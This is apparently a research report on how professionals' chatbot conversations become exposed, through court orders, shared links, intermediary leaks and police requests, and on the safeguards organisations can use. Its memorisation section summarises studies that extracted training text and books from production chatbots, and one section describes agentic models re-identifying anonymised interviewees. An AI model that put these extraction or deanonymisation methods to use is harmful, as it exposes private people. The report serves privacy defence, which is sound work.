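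Paying for a business product does not automatically protect privilege. The Milbank lawyers in Bloomberg Government warn that some plans marketed to professionals can fall under consumer terms, and that even a company's own lawyers might waive privilege by using them. They are right about ChatGPT Pro, which is a personal plan, but wrong to include Claude Team, which Anthropic places under commercial terms. A lawyer should therefore keep a copy of the agreement that governs the account. Prosecutors in *Heppner* needed only to quote a public policy, and the defence had four days to respond.

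The Milbank lawyers advise that a lawyer who wants a client to use AI should give the instruction in writing, name a suitable organisational account, choose which documents go into it and have the client share the results. These steps would improve the client's position on all the points where Heppner's was weak, although no court in these cases has approved the arrangement.

A company executive under investigation may need a chatbot account provided by their own lawyer. If the executive uses the company's chatbot, the company controls the data and any privilege. Its interests may differ from the executive's, and it could give the chats to investigators.

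Curl and Kshirsagar want bar associations to issue new guidance because the ABA's two opinions focus on lawyers' use of technology, and Heppner was a client. They think lawyers should have to advise clients on using AI. That conversation can be awkward because, as Bloomberg Government's *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?* notes, clients may suspect that lawyers who tell them not to use a chatbot are trying to protect their own fees. It would help to have the conversation at the first meeting, before the client goes home and types the lawyer's advice into a chatbot.

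## How stored conversations have reached outsiders

FBI agents took Bradley Heppner's Claude documents from his home, so Anthropic's copies of the chats played no part in his case. Other conversations have reached outsiders from the servers where companies stored them. A court has made OpenAI give millions of chats to newspapers' lawyers, some ChatGPT users have accidentally made their own chats appear in Google's search results, and an intermediary has left its customers' chats open to anyone on the internet. Authorities also obtain chats from the companies, in small but fast-rising numbers. Many people fear that a chatbot will repeat one user's secrets to another, but there is much less evidence of that.

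### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles to build their AI models without permission. Other news organisations brought similar claims. A chat in which ChatGPT recited an article would help their case, so they sought OpenAI's records of users' conversations and asked the court to stop the company from deleting any. According to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep and separately store any chat records it would otherwise delete from then on.

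Under the order, deleted chats still vanished from the user's screen, but OpenAI could no longer erase its own copies after the usual 30 days. The order affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus and Pro plans as affected, along with ChatGPT Team, which organisations buy. The order also covered businesses that had built their own software on OpenAI's models, unless they had arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were exempt.

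A small charity that had paid for Team accounts to protect its clients therefore had no more protection than someone using ChatGPT for free. Customers with a no-storage agreement had the most reliable protection, because OpenAI had no copy of their conversations to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, as Wang confirmed in an order of 9 October. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes two exceptions: OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved and data from accounts that the Times had flagged. That October, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, though none from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team could open it. The period probably starts in April because chats that users had deleted in the month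 before the order were still waiting for removal.

The order may have affected the New South Wales flood programme's spreadsheet. If the contractor deleted the chat between mid-May and late September 2025, the court required OpenAI to keep it, and OpenAI may still have a copy.

It is unclear how fully OpenAI obeyed the order. In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They say the company kept deleting chats after the order because it had decided that complying would be too hard. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). If the newspapers are right, some of the chats that users deleted were in fact erased, in breach of the order. Either way,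 someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 has no practical way to find out whether OpenAI still has it.

### Twenty million chats for the newspapers' lawyers

Under the preservation order, OpenAI kept deleted chats for longer, which exposed nothing by itself. Under a later order, which people often confuse with the first, OpenAI gave outsiders a different set of chats that it had kept in the normal way between December 2022 and November 2024.

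The newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search those 20 million and hand over only the chats that concerned the newspapers' articles (OpenAI, 2025). The newspapers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. They still wanted all 20 million, partly because negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking.

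Wang sided with the newspapers in November 2025. She thought users had enough protection because OpenAI had de-identified the chats and a protective order already limited what each side could do with the other's documents. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

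OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court refused to give a regulator thousands of wiretapped conversations before the relevant ones were identified. Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interests weaker because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. That is true of someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash, but the client in a social worker's case note disclosed nothing to OpenAI and probably doesn't know the chat exists.

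The de-identification also caused a dispute. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after software had blacked out more than 19 billion pieces of text. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per chat and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, but the newspapers complained that it still hid their names and web addresses. A judge in such a dispute has to balance the usefulness of the evidence against the privacy of people who are not in court to argue for themselves.

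OpenAI insisted throughout that removing identifying details would not make the chats anonymous. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) called the newspapers' use of the word "anonymization" false. It noted that after AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument is right, and it applies equally to the de-identified chats that chatbot companies keep for their own purposes.

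Only a limited group can see the sample. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant. The newspapers' lawyers and experts are still outsiders, so any case information that was not redacted has been exposed to them, if not to the public.

The chance that a particular professional's chats are in the sample depends on how many chats OpenAI had in total. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the number in the tens of billions. If it was 40 billion and the selection was random, each chat had a 1 in 2,000 chance of inclusion, and a worker with 500 stored chats had about a 22% chance of having at least one in the sample. The Victorian child protection worker was using ChatGPT in September 2023, in the middle of the period the sample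 covers.

Besides the 20 million chats, OpenAI had another set of 78 million de-identified conversations, which it had put together by June 2023 and used to test whether ChatGPT was reproducing other people's text. It resisted giving these to the newspapers, partly on privacy grounds, until the court ordered it to. In May 2026, it told them that the set had been available on a computer for their inspection since April 2025. If so, the newspapers could already have read the chats during months when OpenAI was objecting to their release. In a separate copyright case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to hand over a sample of five million records of prompts and answers.

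### Chats that users published themselves

ChatGPT users can turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. In 2025, the sharing window included a checkbox that made the chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list the page. Stokel-Walker reported in *Google is indexing ChatGPT conversations* (2025) that a simple search brought up nearly 4,500 of these pages, some about people's health and relationships. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, conceding that it had made accidental sharing too easy, and worked with search engines to remove the pages.

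By then, other people had made copies. Cox's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (2025) describes a researcher who had collected almost 100,000 shared chats. Deleting a shared link stops new visitors from opening it, but anyone who saved the page still has the text.

Users had to tick the box themselves, so OpenAI could reasonably say it had asked them first. But many probably wanted only to send a link to one person. A support worker might share a draft with her manager and tick "discoverable" because she thinks he will need it to find the page. OpenAI left the account holder's name off shared pages, but Dana R.'s name and plans would still be visible.

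At least one of the indexed chats appears to contain a professional's case information. The investigator Henk van Ess described it in his newsletter, Digital Digging, in August 2025. The user, writing in Italian, claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company that wanted to move an indigenous community in the Amazon off its land to build a dam, and asked how to get the lowest price in the negotiations. Nobody has confirmed that the user was a lawyer or that the project was real. If both were true, a client's negotiating position was on a public web page where the community's representatives could have found it.

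### A second company with a copy

Some people use ChatGPT or Claude through another company's app. One such company, 302.ai, offers models from several makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in online storage that anyone could open. Most of the data was images, video and sound, but it also included more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

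Each log recorded the user's prompt, the answer, the time and the model used. Some included dates of birth, home addresses and contact details. More than 26,000 compressed folders held conversation summaries and files that users had attached. Users also appear to have uploaded other documents for private analysis. The archive also contained customer support chats from a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may not have known that 302.ai existed.

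The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers thought someone had probably left the storage open by accident, and they found no evidence that criminals had copied anything. But the researchers had opened the files themselves, so at least some chats had reached outsiders.

An intermediary adds to the risk because it can keep its own copy of a conversation. When a customer sends a request, 302.ai passes it to the company that runs the model and then returns the answer. Both companies may store the exchange. The logs included the cost of each request, so 302.ai may have kept them partly for billing. A customer who had checked OpenAI's terms would have learned nothing about 302.ai's storage, and deleting a chat at one company would not necessarily delete it at the other. The leak happened entirely at the intermediary, so it does not show any weakness in OpenAI's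 or Anthropic's security.

Chat & Ask AI, an app that also connects its users to other companies' models, exposed many more conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher got into the app's database because its makers had set up the storage badly. He could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he extracted a million of them to analyse. The database held users' complete chat histories, so one mistake could reveal everything a professional had entered about every client.

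Using a chatbot directly from the company that makes the model leaves one stored copy of a conversation instead of two, but that copy can also leak. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek left its users' chat histories open on the internet, according to Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. So an employer that bans unknown apps still needs to check the security of the one it approves.

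### Requests for a particular person's chats

The newspapers wanted a large sample of chats from unnamed users, whereas police and other authorities usually want the records of one account. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the authorities' requests, separating those for content (what the user typed and the chatbot answered) from those for account details such as a name or email address.

The latest figures, in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, cover January to June 2026 but do not show how often OpenAI handed anything over. OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 include that information, and Anthropic's report for late 2025 includes the same for Anthropic.

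| Company and period | Content requests received | Content handed over | Account detail requests received | Details handed over | Emergency requests received | Data handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 57 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 224 | 146 | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | Not published | 620 | Not published | 28 | Not published |
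| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Authorities' requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in 18 months, but they remain very rare for a service with more than a billion weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave authorities the contents of 84 accounts. It met 83% of the requests for content, so users can't rely on the company to refuse when police ask for their chats.

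The totals leave out US national security requests. Anthropic reports these separately, a year late and only as a range. For 2024, the range was 0 to 99.

Neither company gives the account holders' occupations, so it is unclear from the reports whether any were professionals. Police investigating a professional could still obtain information about clients. If detectives got a warrant for a social worker's ChatGPT account because they suspected her of fraud, they would also receive whatever she had typed about the families she worked with.

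OpenAI also sends reports to outsiders without being asked. In the first half of 2026, it made 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, about 159 times the number of government requests it received. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find on their services. Most of OpenAI's reports presumably concern people who should be reported, but a child protection worker who uploads evidence from a case could be reported too. OpenAI does not publish how often reports turn out to have an innocent explanation.

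Private litigants can also try to get chats. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for lawyers in civil cases who want a user's data, and promises to notify the user first where it legally can. A father in a custody dispute, for example, might request the chats of the social worker who assessed him. His request could fail, as the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward* did. OpenAI's figures on government requests would not include it, whether or not it succeeded.

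### Whether a model can repeat a case note

In all of these routes, someone obtains a stored copy. If a model memorised a chat, an outsider could get the text from the model itself, even after the company had deleted the original.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text, and training slightly adjusts the model each time to make the right word more likely. A sentence that appears once among trillions of words usually has little effect. If the same sentence appears hundreds of times, the adjustments accumulate until the model can complete it almost perfectly.

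Small increases in a model's chance of getting each word right can greatly increase its chance of reproducing a whole passage, because it has to get every word right in turn. If a model gives each correct word in a 20-word passage a 50% chance, it will produce the whole passage about once in a million attempts. At 99% per word, it will succeed about 82% of the time. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel observed this steep rise in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), where models reproduced passages that occurred ten times in their training text about a thousand times as often as passages that occurred once.

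Early studies showed that language models can memorise their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues checked 1,800 passages produced by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and confirmed that 604 were copies of its training text. Dozens of these contained people's names or contact details. Some copied text came from only one web page, but it typically appeared many times on that page, so it is weaker evidence that a model would memorise a case note uploaded once.

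Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that a commercial chatbot could also leak its training text. For about $200, they got ChatGPT to produce more than 10,000 distinct passages from that text, some containing real people's contact details. The version they tested is long out of date, but the study showed that training a model to behave as a polite assistant does not necessarily erase what it has memorised.

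Research since then has mostly looked at books, because of the copyright lawsuits. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that a large model from Meta had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but not most of the books they tested. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 4% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People have quoted and copied Harry Potter all over the internet, so these results fit the earlier finding about repetition. They also show that a company's safeguards make a large difference to how much text can be extracted.

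A model's limited capacity is another reason to think most details mentioned only once are lost. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 32 gigabytes, while its training text might take up 60,000 gigabytes. The researchers measured much smaller models, so the figure may not carry over, and an average doesn't show which passages a model will keep.

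It may be harder to predict which personal details a model will reproduce than which books. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that a model could see an email address in training without reproducing it, then start to reproduce it after further training on similar-looking addresses. Removing some people's addresses from the training data could also lead the model to reproduce other people's. A company that tested its model for leaks once and then kept training it could therefore miss later leaks.

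The risk from memorisation is probably tiny for a negotiator who mentions once that Leyla's team will take the river road on Tuesday. It would be higher for someone who pastes the same page of background about a family into every new chat. Someone who did this weekly for a year would create 52 copies, all of which could enter the training text if the account allowed it. Companies can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training, but copies with small differences are harder to catch.

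There is no well-documented public case of ChatGPT or Claude reproducing another user's private chat from its training data. This is only somewhat reassuring, because outside researchers would struggle to recognise such a case. Nasr and colleagues confirmed their findings by matching ChatGPT's answers to text already on the internet. They could not have confirmed a private case note this way, because they had no original to compare it with. If a chatbot produced a real note about a stranger's children, most readers would assume it was invented.

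### Which routes have the best evidence

The court-ordered handover is the best documented. Judges' orders and filings from both sides record how many chats OpenAI gave the newspapers and when, although the chats themselves remain secret. The indexed share links are almost as well documented, because anyone could open the pages and OpenAI acknowledged the problem. I would rank requests by authorities third, because the companies' own counts confirm that they hand over chats but don't show what was in them.

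The evidence on intermediaries is weaker because it comes mainly from the researchers who found the open storage, and nobody knows who else had looked at it. The evidence is weakest for memorisation of users' chats. Laboratory studies show how it could happen, but only with text that was public or that the researchers had chosen.

At least two known exposures seem to have involved a professional's case information, and in both the users had shared the chats themselves. One was the Italian chat about the dam. In the other, which Zhang and colleagues found among conversations shared through a browser extension, an apparent lawyer had pasted in client information for an opening statement. Neither user's profession has been confirmed, and there is no report of harm to a client in either case.

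The newspapers' sample of 20 million chats very probably includes more chats about professionals' clients. If only one in 10,000 concerned a client, that would be 2,000 chats. The lawyers have little reason to read those chats, because they are looking for copied news articles. The people described are unlikely to learn that they were included, because OpenAI removed the names anyone would need to find them.

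## What removing names, changing settings and switching tools can protect

Professionals have little control over who obtains a chat once it is on a company's servers. They can do more before sending it, by removing names, changing the account's settings or using a different tool, and their employers can block chatbots or train staff. Some of these safeguards prevent disclosure to the chatbot company, some make exposure less likely, and some only limit the damage when exposure happens.

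### One woman out of 30

One of the negotiators interviewed by Ma and colleagues suggested calling a country "A", which takes almost no effort. An intruder who searches a stolen chat history for the name of a country or an armed group will then not find it, but other details in the text can still identify people.

Suppose an aid worker pastes in this invented field note, with every name removed: "Country A, district B. On Tuesday one of the clinic heads told us that fighters take half her medicine." A local commander gets hold of it and recognises his own district. He can then narrow down the source:

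| Detail in the note | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Works in a clinic in the district | 30 |
| Runs a clinic | 5 |
| Is a woman | 2 |
| Met the team on Tuesday | 1 |

Cutting "on Tuesday" would bring the group back to two women, which is still unsafe because a commander who would hurt one may hurt both. Cutting "her" might not help at all, because the job and the date still identify her if the team met no other clinic head that day.

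The aid worker could instead write, "Health workers say that fighters take much of the clinics' medicine." Now any of the 30 could be the source, and ChatGPT can still help draft an appeal to the commander. But if only the five clinic heads know how much medicine goes missing, this wording still narrows the source to them.

A reviewer at OpenAI who read the original note probably couldn't identify the woman, but the commander might do so within a minute. De-identification therefore works better against strangers than against people who know the area, who are often the ones with a reason to do harm. Thorough de-identification keeps the company from learning who is involved, but the company still receives the rest of the text.

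For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 volunteers from Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network that provides food and medical aid during the war. Some volunteers feared that entering details about operations or the people they helped into AI tools could put lives at risk. Before giving any transcripts to ChatGPT for translation and analysis, the researchers checked whether location, role and experience together could identify someone, and made details vaguer where necessary. They also turned off the setting that allows chats to be used for training.

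They used a personal ChatGPT Pro account, so their main protection was the work they had done on the text. Two team members belonged to the network and could judge what its other members would recognise. A negotiator with a meeting in an hour has much less time for this and may not know the district as well.

### What a model can work out

Software can now do some of the work of identifying people whose names have been removed, at least if they have left traces online. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a test on 24 interviews with scientists, taken from a set that Anthropic had published without names. A model with web search identified the scientists in six of them by matching the projects they described to published papers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent can match the results of work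 that would take a human investigator hours.

Neither set of interviews came with a list of correct answers, so in *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people. The five best of their 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to remove the names from 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person. The average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Presidio changed less than half a percent of the text and left in ordinary phrases about a person's role, project and dates, which were enough to identify them.

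Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34%. But some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also make the advice worse. If a negotiator writes that a clinic lacks food when it actually lacks fuel, ChatGPT may suggest an offer that the other side does not want.

These figures do not measure the risk for a clinic head in a war zone. Everyone in the interviews had described themselves on Reddit and had at least one public web page, while she may have none. A reader with local knowledge is probably a greater threat to her than a model with a search engine.

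### How well people hide the clues

Most people are poor judges of what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Wang, Taft and colleagues showed each of 240 US adults four short artificial comments. A model could infer one of eight facts about the writer, such as age or place of birth, from each comment. On average, participants spotted the fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%, though occupation alone cut the group in the clinic note from 30 to five.

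The researchers then revealed the fact and asked people to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One comment mentioned "driving them around", from which a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model could still infer the job.

ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the comments, but a professional who asks ChatGPT to disguise a case note has already disclosed it. Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal details, succeeded with 24% when it replaced them with labels and 12% when it made them vaguer. Both Rescriber rates cover only the comments in which it found such details, and its designers built it to catch explicit details rather than hints.

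Wang and colleagues also examined the methods people used in 124 of the rewrites. Most paraphrased, which worked 37% of the time. Making a detail more general worked 67% of the time and deleting it 63%. The researchers tried to choose equal numbers of successes and failures, so all three rates are too high, but the differences between them are still useful. In the clinic note, changing "clinic head" to "health worker" adds 25 people to the group, but paraphrasing "told us" as "mentioned to us" protects nobody.

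A worker in real life may do worse than these participants, because nobody tells the worker which fact to hide.

### Software that disguises text

Better software can find more of the details that identify a person. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, collected 53 real interviews that a model with web search had already traced to particular people. After Presidio removed the names, the models they tested could still identify 26 to 40 of the 53. Asking a model once to anonymise each interview left 11 to 33 identifiable. The researchers' own system finds the details that could identify the person and rewrites those passages. The best versions of this system left zero to seven interviews identifiable.

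The versions that gave this protection typically kept only about three-quarters of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 96% for Presidio. In a negotiator's transcript, the missing quarter could include the commander's reason for refusing a deal.

The system also worked well with open-weight models, which organisations can download and run on their own computers. But in the test, the researchers ran these models through an online service and used another model with web search to find the revealing details. An aid organisation that copied the set-up exactly would therefore send the original transcript to outsiders before it was disguised.

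An organisation can keep the step of detecting identifying details on its own machines. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) reports that, in two case studies, locally run models found over 91% of these details and did better than manual review. But if a note contains ten such details and the software has an independent 91% chance of catching each, it will catch all ten only about 39% of the time.

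Field notes in languages other than English can be harder to anonymise. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a test on Malaysian text, found that tools not based on language models could miss local identifiers or remove too much of the Malay. An aid organisation should test any such tool on its own notes before relying on it.

### Warnings before and after sending

Researchers have also tried prompting people to protect details themselves. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo asked ten computer science students to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages in an imitation of ChatGPT. The invented documents contained names, addresses, social security numbers and other sensitive details. The researchers did not tell the students the study was about privacy.

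In the first session, eight students shared most of these details and showed no sign of considering privacy. Another left out a few at first but later stopped doing so, and the tenth barely used the chatbot.

In the second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send any of six kinds of detail. The panel offered to replace each detail with a label, a fake value or, in some cases, a vaguer version, but the student could also send the message unchanged. The detection software ran in the browser, so the warning appeared before the details were sent. Three students replaced everything the panel flagged, five replaced some of it and one replaced nothing. The tenth again hardly used the chatbot.

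The panel was less effective at protecting details outside its six categories. Four students noticed or suspected that their text contained such details, including a bank account number, but left them in. Only one looked for them. A similar panel might remove the commander's name from a negotiator's note but leave "his brother-in-law".

It also mattered whose details students were sharing. One student was warier of sharing their own contact details than someone else's, which they admitted "is not good". Another did not mind sharing their own. Employers cannot assume that people who guard their own privacy will be as careful with a client's.

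The students seem to have learned that masking details can protect information. In a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo report that before the study, three of the ten described masking as a way to protect information, and at least a week afterwards, all ten did. But all ten used the panel in their second session, so practice with the tasks may explain part of the change in their behaviour. Knowing how to mask details also doesn't guarantee that someone will keep doing it without a reminder.

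*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a larger experiment, tested AI help with editing transcripts after a conversation. A chatbot interviewed 188 people in the US about using AI in job interviews. The researchers randomly assigned 66 of them to submit the transcript unchanged, 62 to edit it freely and 60 to edit it with AI help. The software highlighted identifying details and suggested replacing each with a label or a vaguer phrase.

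| Result | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|
| Change in identifying details | Up 2.6% | Down 41.2% |
| People who reduced their identifying details | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Agreement that editing improved their sense of privacy control (out of 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 |

People who edited freely often corrected typing errors or added to their answers, and some of the additions contained new personal details. Yet they felt about as much in control as the people with AI help. An employer would therefore learn little about whether staff remove details by only asking if they feel confident doing so. The AI-aided edits had no significant effect on the quality of the answers.

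Even with help, more than half of the details remained. The quarter of participants who had revealed the most began with about 13 details each and removed only 36% of them on average. The researchers counted details but did not test whether anyone could still identify the speaker. In the clinic note, a single remaining detail could determine whether the person was identifiable.

For a professional, the bigger problem would be timing, because the interviewer and the detection software both used OpenAI's models, so OpenAI received every detail before anyone could remove it. Editing the transcript afterwards protected people from those who read it later. To prevent disclosure, the check has to run on the worker's device before the text leaves it, as the students' panel did.

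### Settings and contracts

Turning off training is free and takes a minute. It generally keeps new chats from being used to train later models, but the company still receives and stores them.

People may also become less careful after changing the setting. One student in the panel study stopped masking details after turning off training and memory, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. That is a reasonable argument that the company won't train on the chats, but someone could still steal the chats it stores. Many users misunderstand these settings, so others could easily make the same mistake.

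An organisational account can give the employer control over how long chats are kept, and lets it close the accounts of people who leave. With such an account, the Victorian department might have been able to read the child protection worker's prompts instead of inferring them. The AI company still receives the text, but on terms the employer has accepted.

The contract may not reveal every company that handles the text. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in November that a security incident at a supplier, Fireworks AI, had exposed some Notion AI chats. Before signing, an employer should ask which subcontractors receive the chats, what each one stores and for how long. Staff may also paste in whole files because their employer has approved the tool, so a leak could expose more than the few lines they would have risked in a personal account.

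### Running a model in-house

A model on the organisation's own machines can prevent disclosure to a chatbot company without removing anything from the text. A negotiator could give it the full transcript, including the brother-in-law, and get advice that fits the case. Ma and colleagues recommended this in 2024 and noted that some open models already matched or beat ChatGPT in certain areas.

The models have improved since. In Wen and Li's test, two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best set-ups at identifying people, which requires close reading of long transcripts. Smaller models fit on ordinary equipment. One that Li, Wen and Li used has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. A well-equipped laptop can hold that.

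The organisation then has to protect the machine. A thief who takes an unencrypted laptop gets every transcript on it, and a small aid group may be worse at security than OpenAI or Google. In Sudan, just carrying a phone could endanger some of the volunteers in the study by Ali and colleagues, so a laptop full of interviews might be more dangerous than a remote account.

Web search can also undo the benefit of running a model locally. If the model looks up "district B clinic medicine fighters", the search company receives those words. An organisation that wants to keep everything in-house has to turn search off, and the model will then have no information about last week's ceasefire unless the user enters it.

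### Blocking and training staff

Blocking does not depend on a tired worker making the right decision. That is a strong argument for it in child protection, where one bad upload can do severe harm, and it was part of the Victorian regulator's reason for ordering a block.

A worker who has come to rely on ChatGPT can still open it on a personal phone, and might photograph the case file on the office screen because it's quicker than retyping it. The photograph may include the client's name and file number at the top of the page, which the worker would have left out when copying a paragraph.

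Suppose that 100 workers paste case notes into ChatGPT on monitored computers. After their employer blocks it, 80 stop and 20 switch to their phones. If everyone pastes equally often, disclosures fall by 80%, but the employer's logs show a fall of 100%. The employer could conclude that the problem is gone when it can no longer detect the remaining disclosures. The true share of workers who switch could be much higher or lower.

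Some workers may also turn to a service that the block has missed, and that service can be riskier than the one it replaces. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that 302.ai, an intermediary, left business documents open as well as chats. An employer that blocks ChatGPT should therefore offer an approved tool at the same time, as Eindhoven did after checking its network traffic.

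Training is the only one of these measures that can also help when a worker uses their own phone. But people who know the rule may still break it under time pressure or, like the negotiator P4, become less cautious as they use chatbots more. The panel study gives some reason to think that practice on realistic tasks helps, though ten students' survey answers are weak evidence about caseworkers.

A course that only teaches staff to remove names would have left the clinic head identifiable. A more useful course would give each worker one of their own old notes and ask who in the district would recognize the person described. Workers could then remove details until they think nobody would.

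The table compares the safeguards, assuming that staff use them as intended.

| Safeguard | Does it prevent disclosure? | Does it prevent exposure or limit the damage? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names only | Only of the names | Limits damage if a stranger reads the text | Other details identify the person |
| Removing or generalising every telling detail | Yes, of who is involved | Limits damage even if the text leaks | Slow, and people miss clues |
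| Training opt-out | No | Prevents memorisation by later models | The stored copy remains |
| Organisational account | No, but the employer has agreed the terms | Can make exposure less likely | Subcontractors and courts can still obtain chats |
| Model on own machines | Yes, if web search is off | Depends on the organisation's security | Theft or a break-in |
| Blocking | Yes, on work devices | Yes, for text it keeps from being sent | Staff switch to personal devices |
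| Staff training | Yes, if staff leave the information out | Limits damage if staff generalise details | Time pressure and fading caution |

An organisational account and vaguer details are probably enough for routine letters. Information that could get someone killed needs a safeguard that prevents disclosure altogether. If the organisation has no secure machine of its own, the negotiator should plan that part of the talks without a chatbot.

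### After a mistaken upload

Few organisations have a plan for when these safeguards fail. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many have tested plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, advises companies to verify any exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risks and assess whether they must notify anyone.

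Dana R. is due to leave her husband on Friday. If the family support worker realises on Wednesday morning that she sent Dana's plan to ChatGPT from her personal account, she should call her manager at once, so that someone can start protecting Dana while others deal with the chat.

She should save a copy of the conversation before deleting it. Without one, the agency, like the Victorian department, could be unable to tell the family exactly what OpenAI had received. She should store the prompt, the reply and any uploaded file in the agency's secure case system, along with the time, the account and its settings. She should also record whether she shared a link to the chat or connected another service to it. Only the people handling the incident should be able to open this record, because it contains another copy of Dana's plan.

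She can then delete the chat, any copy in the file library, any saved memory that mentions Dana and any shared link. If a lawsuit or official investigation is under way, the agency should ask a lawyer before she deletes anything, because doing so could destroy evidence.

The worker has to contact OpenAI herself or authorise the agency to do so, because the account is hers. She should ask OpenAI to confirm the deletion in writing and to say whether it has kept a copy for security or legal reasons. The message should identify the chat by its date and time, without repeating the plan. She should not use the chatbot's feedback button, which could send the conversation to human reviewers.

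Meanwhile, the manager should work out who could be harmed if the text spread. The prompt includes Dana's name, a mention of her two boys and the street of the refuge, so the other families living there are at risk too. The husband is very unlikely to get the chat from OpenAI. He would have a much better chance if he knew someone who shared the worker's computer, so the agency should ask the worker who else uses it.

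Some leaked information becomes less useful if the agency acts quickly. If Dana can leave on Thursday, a leaked note about leaving on Friday is much less useful to her husband. An aid team can change its route. Nobody can change a medical history or easily move a refuge, so people may need protection for longer when those details leak.

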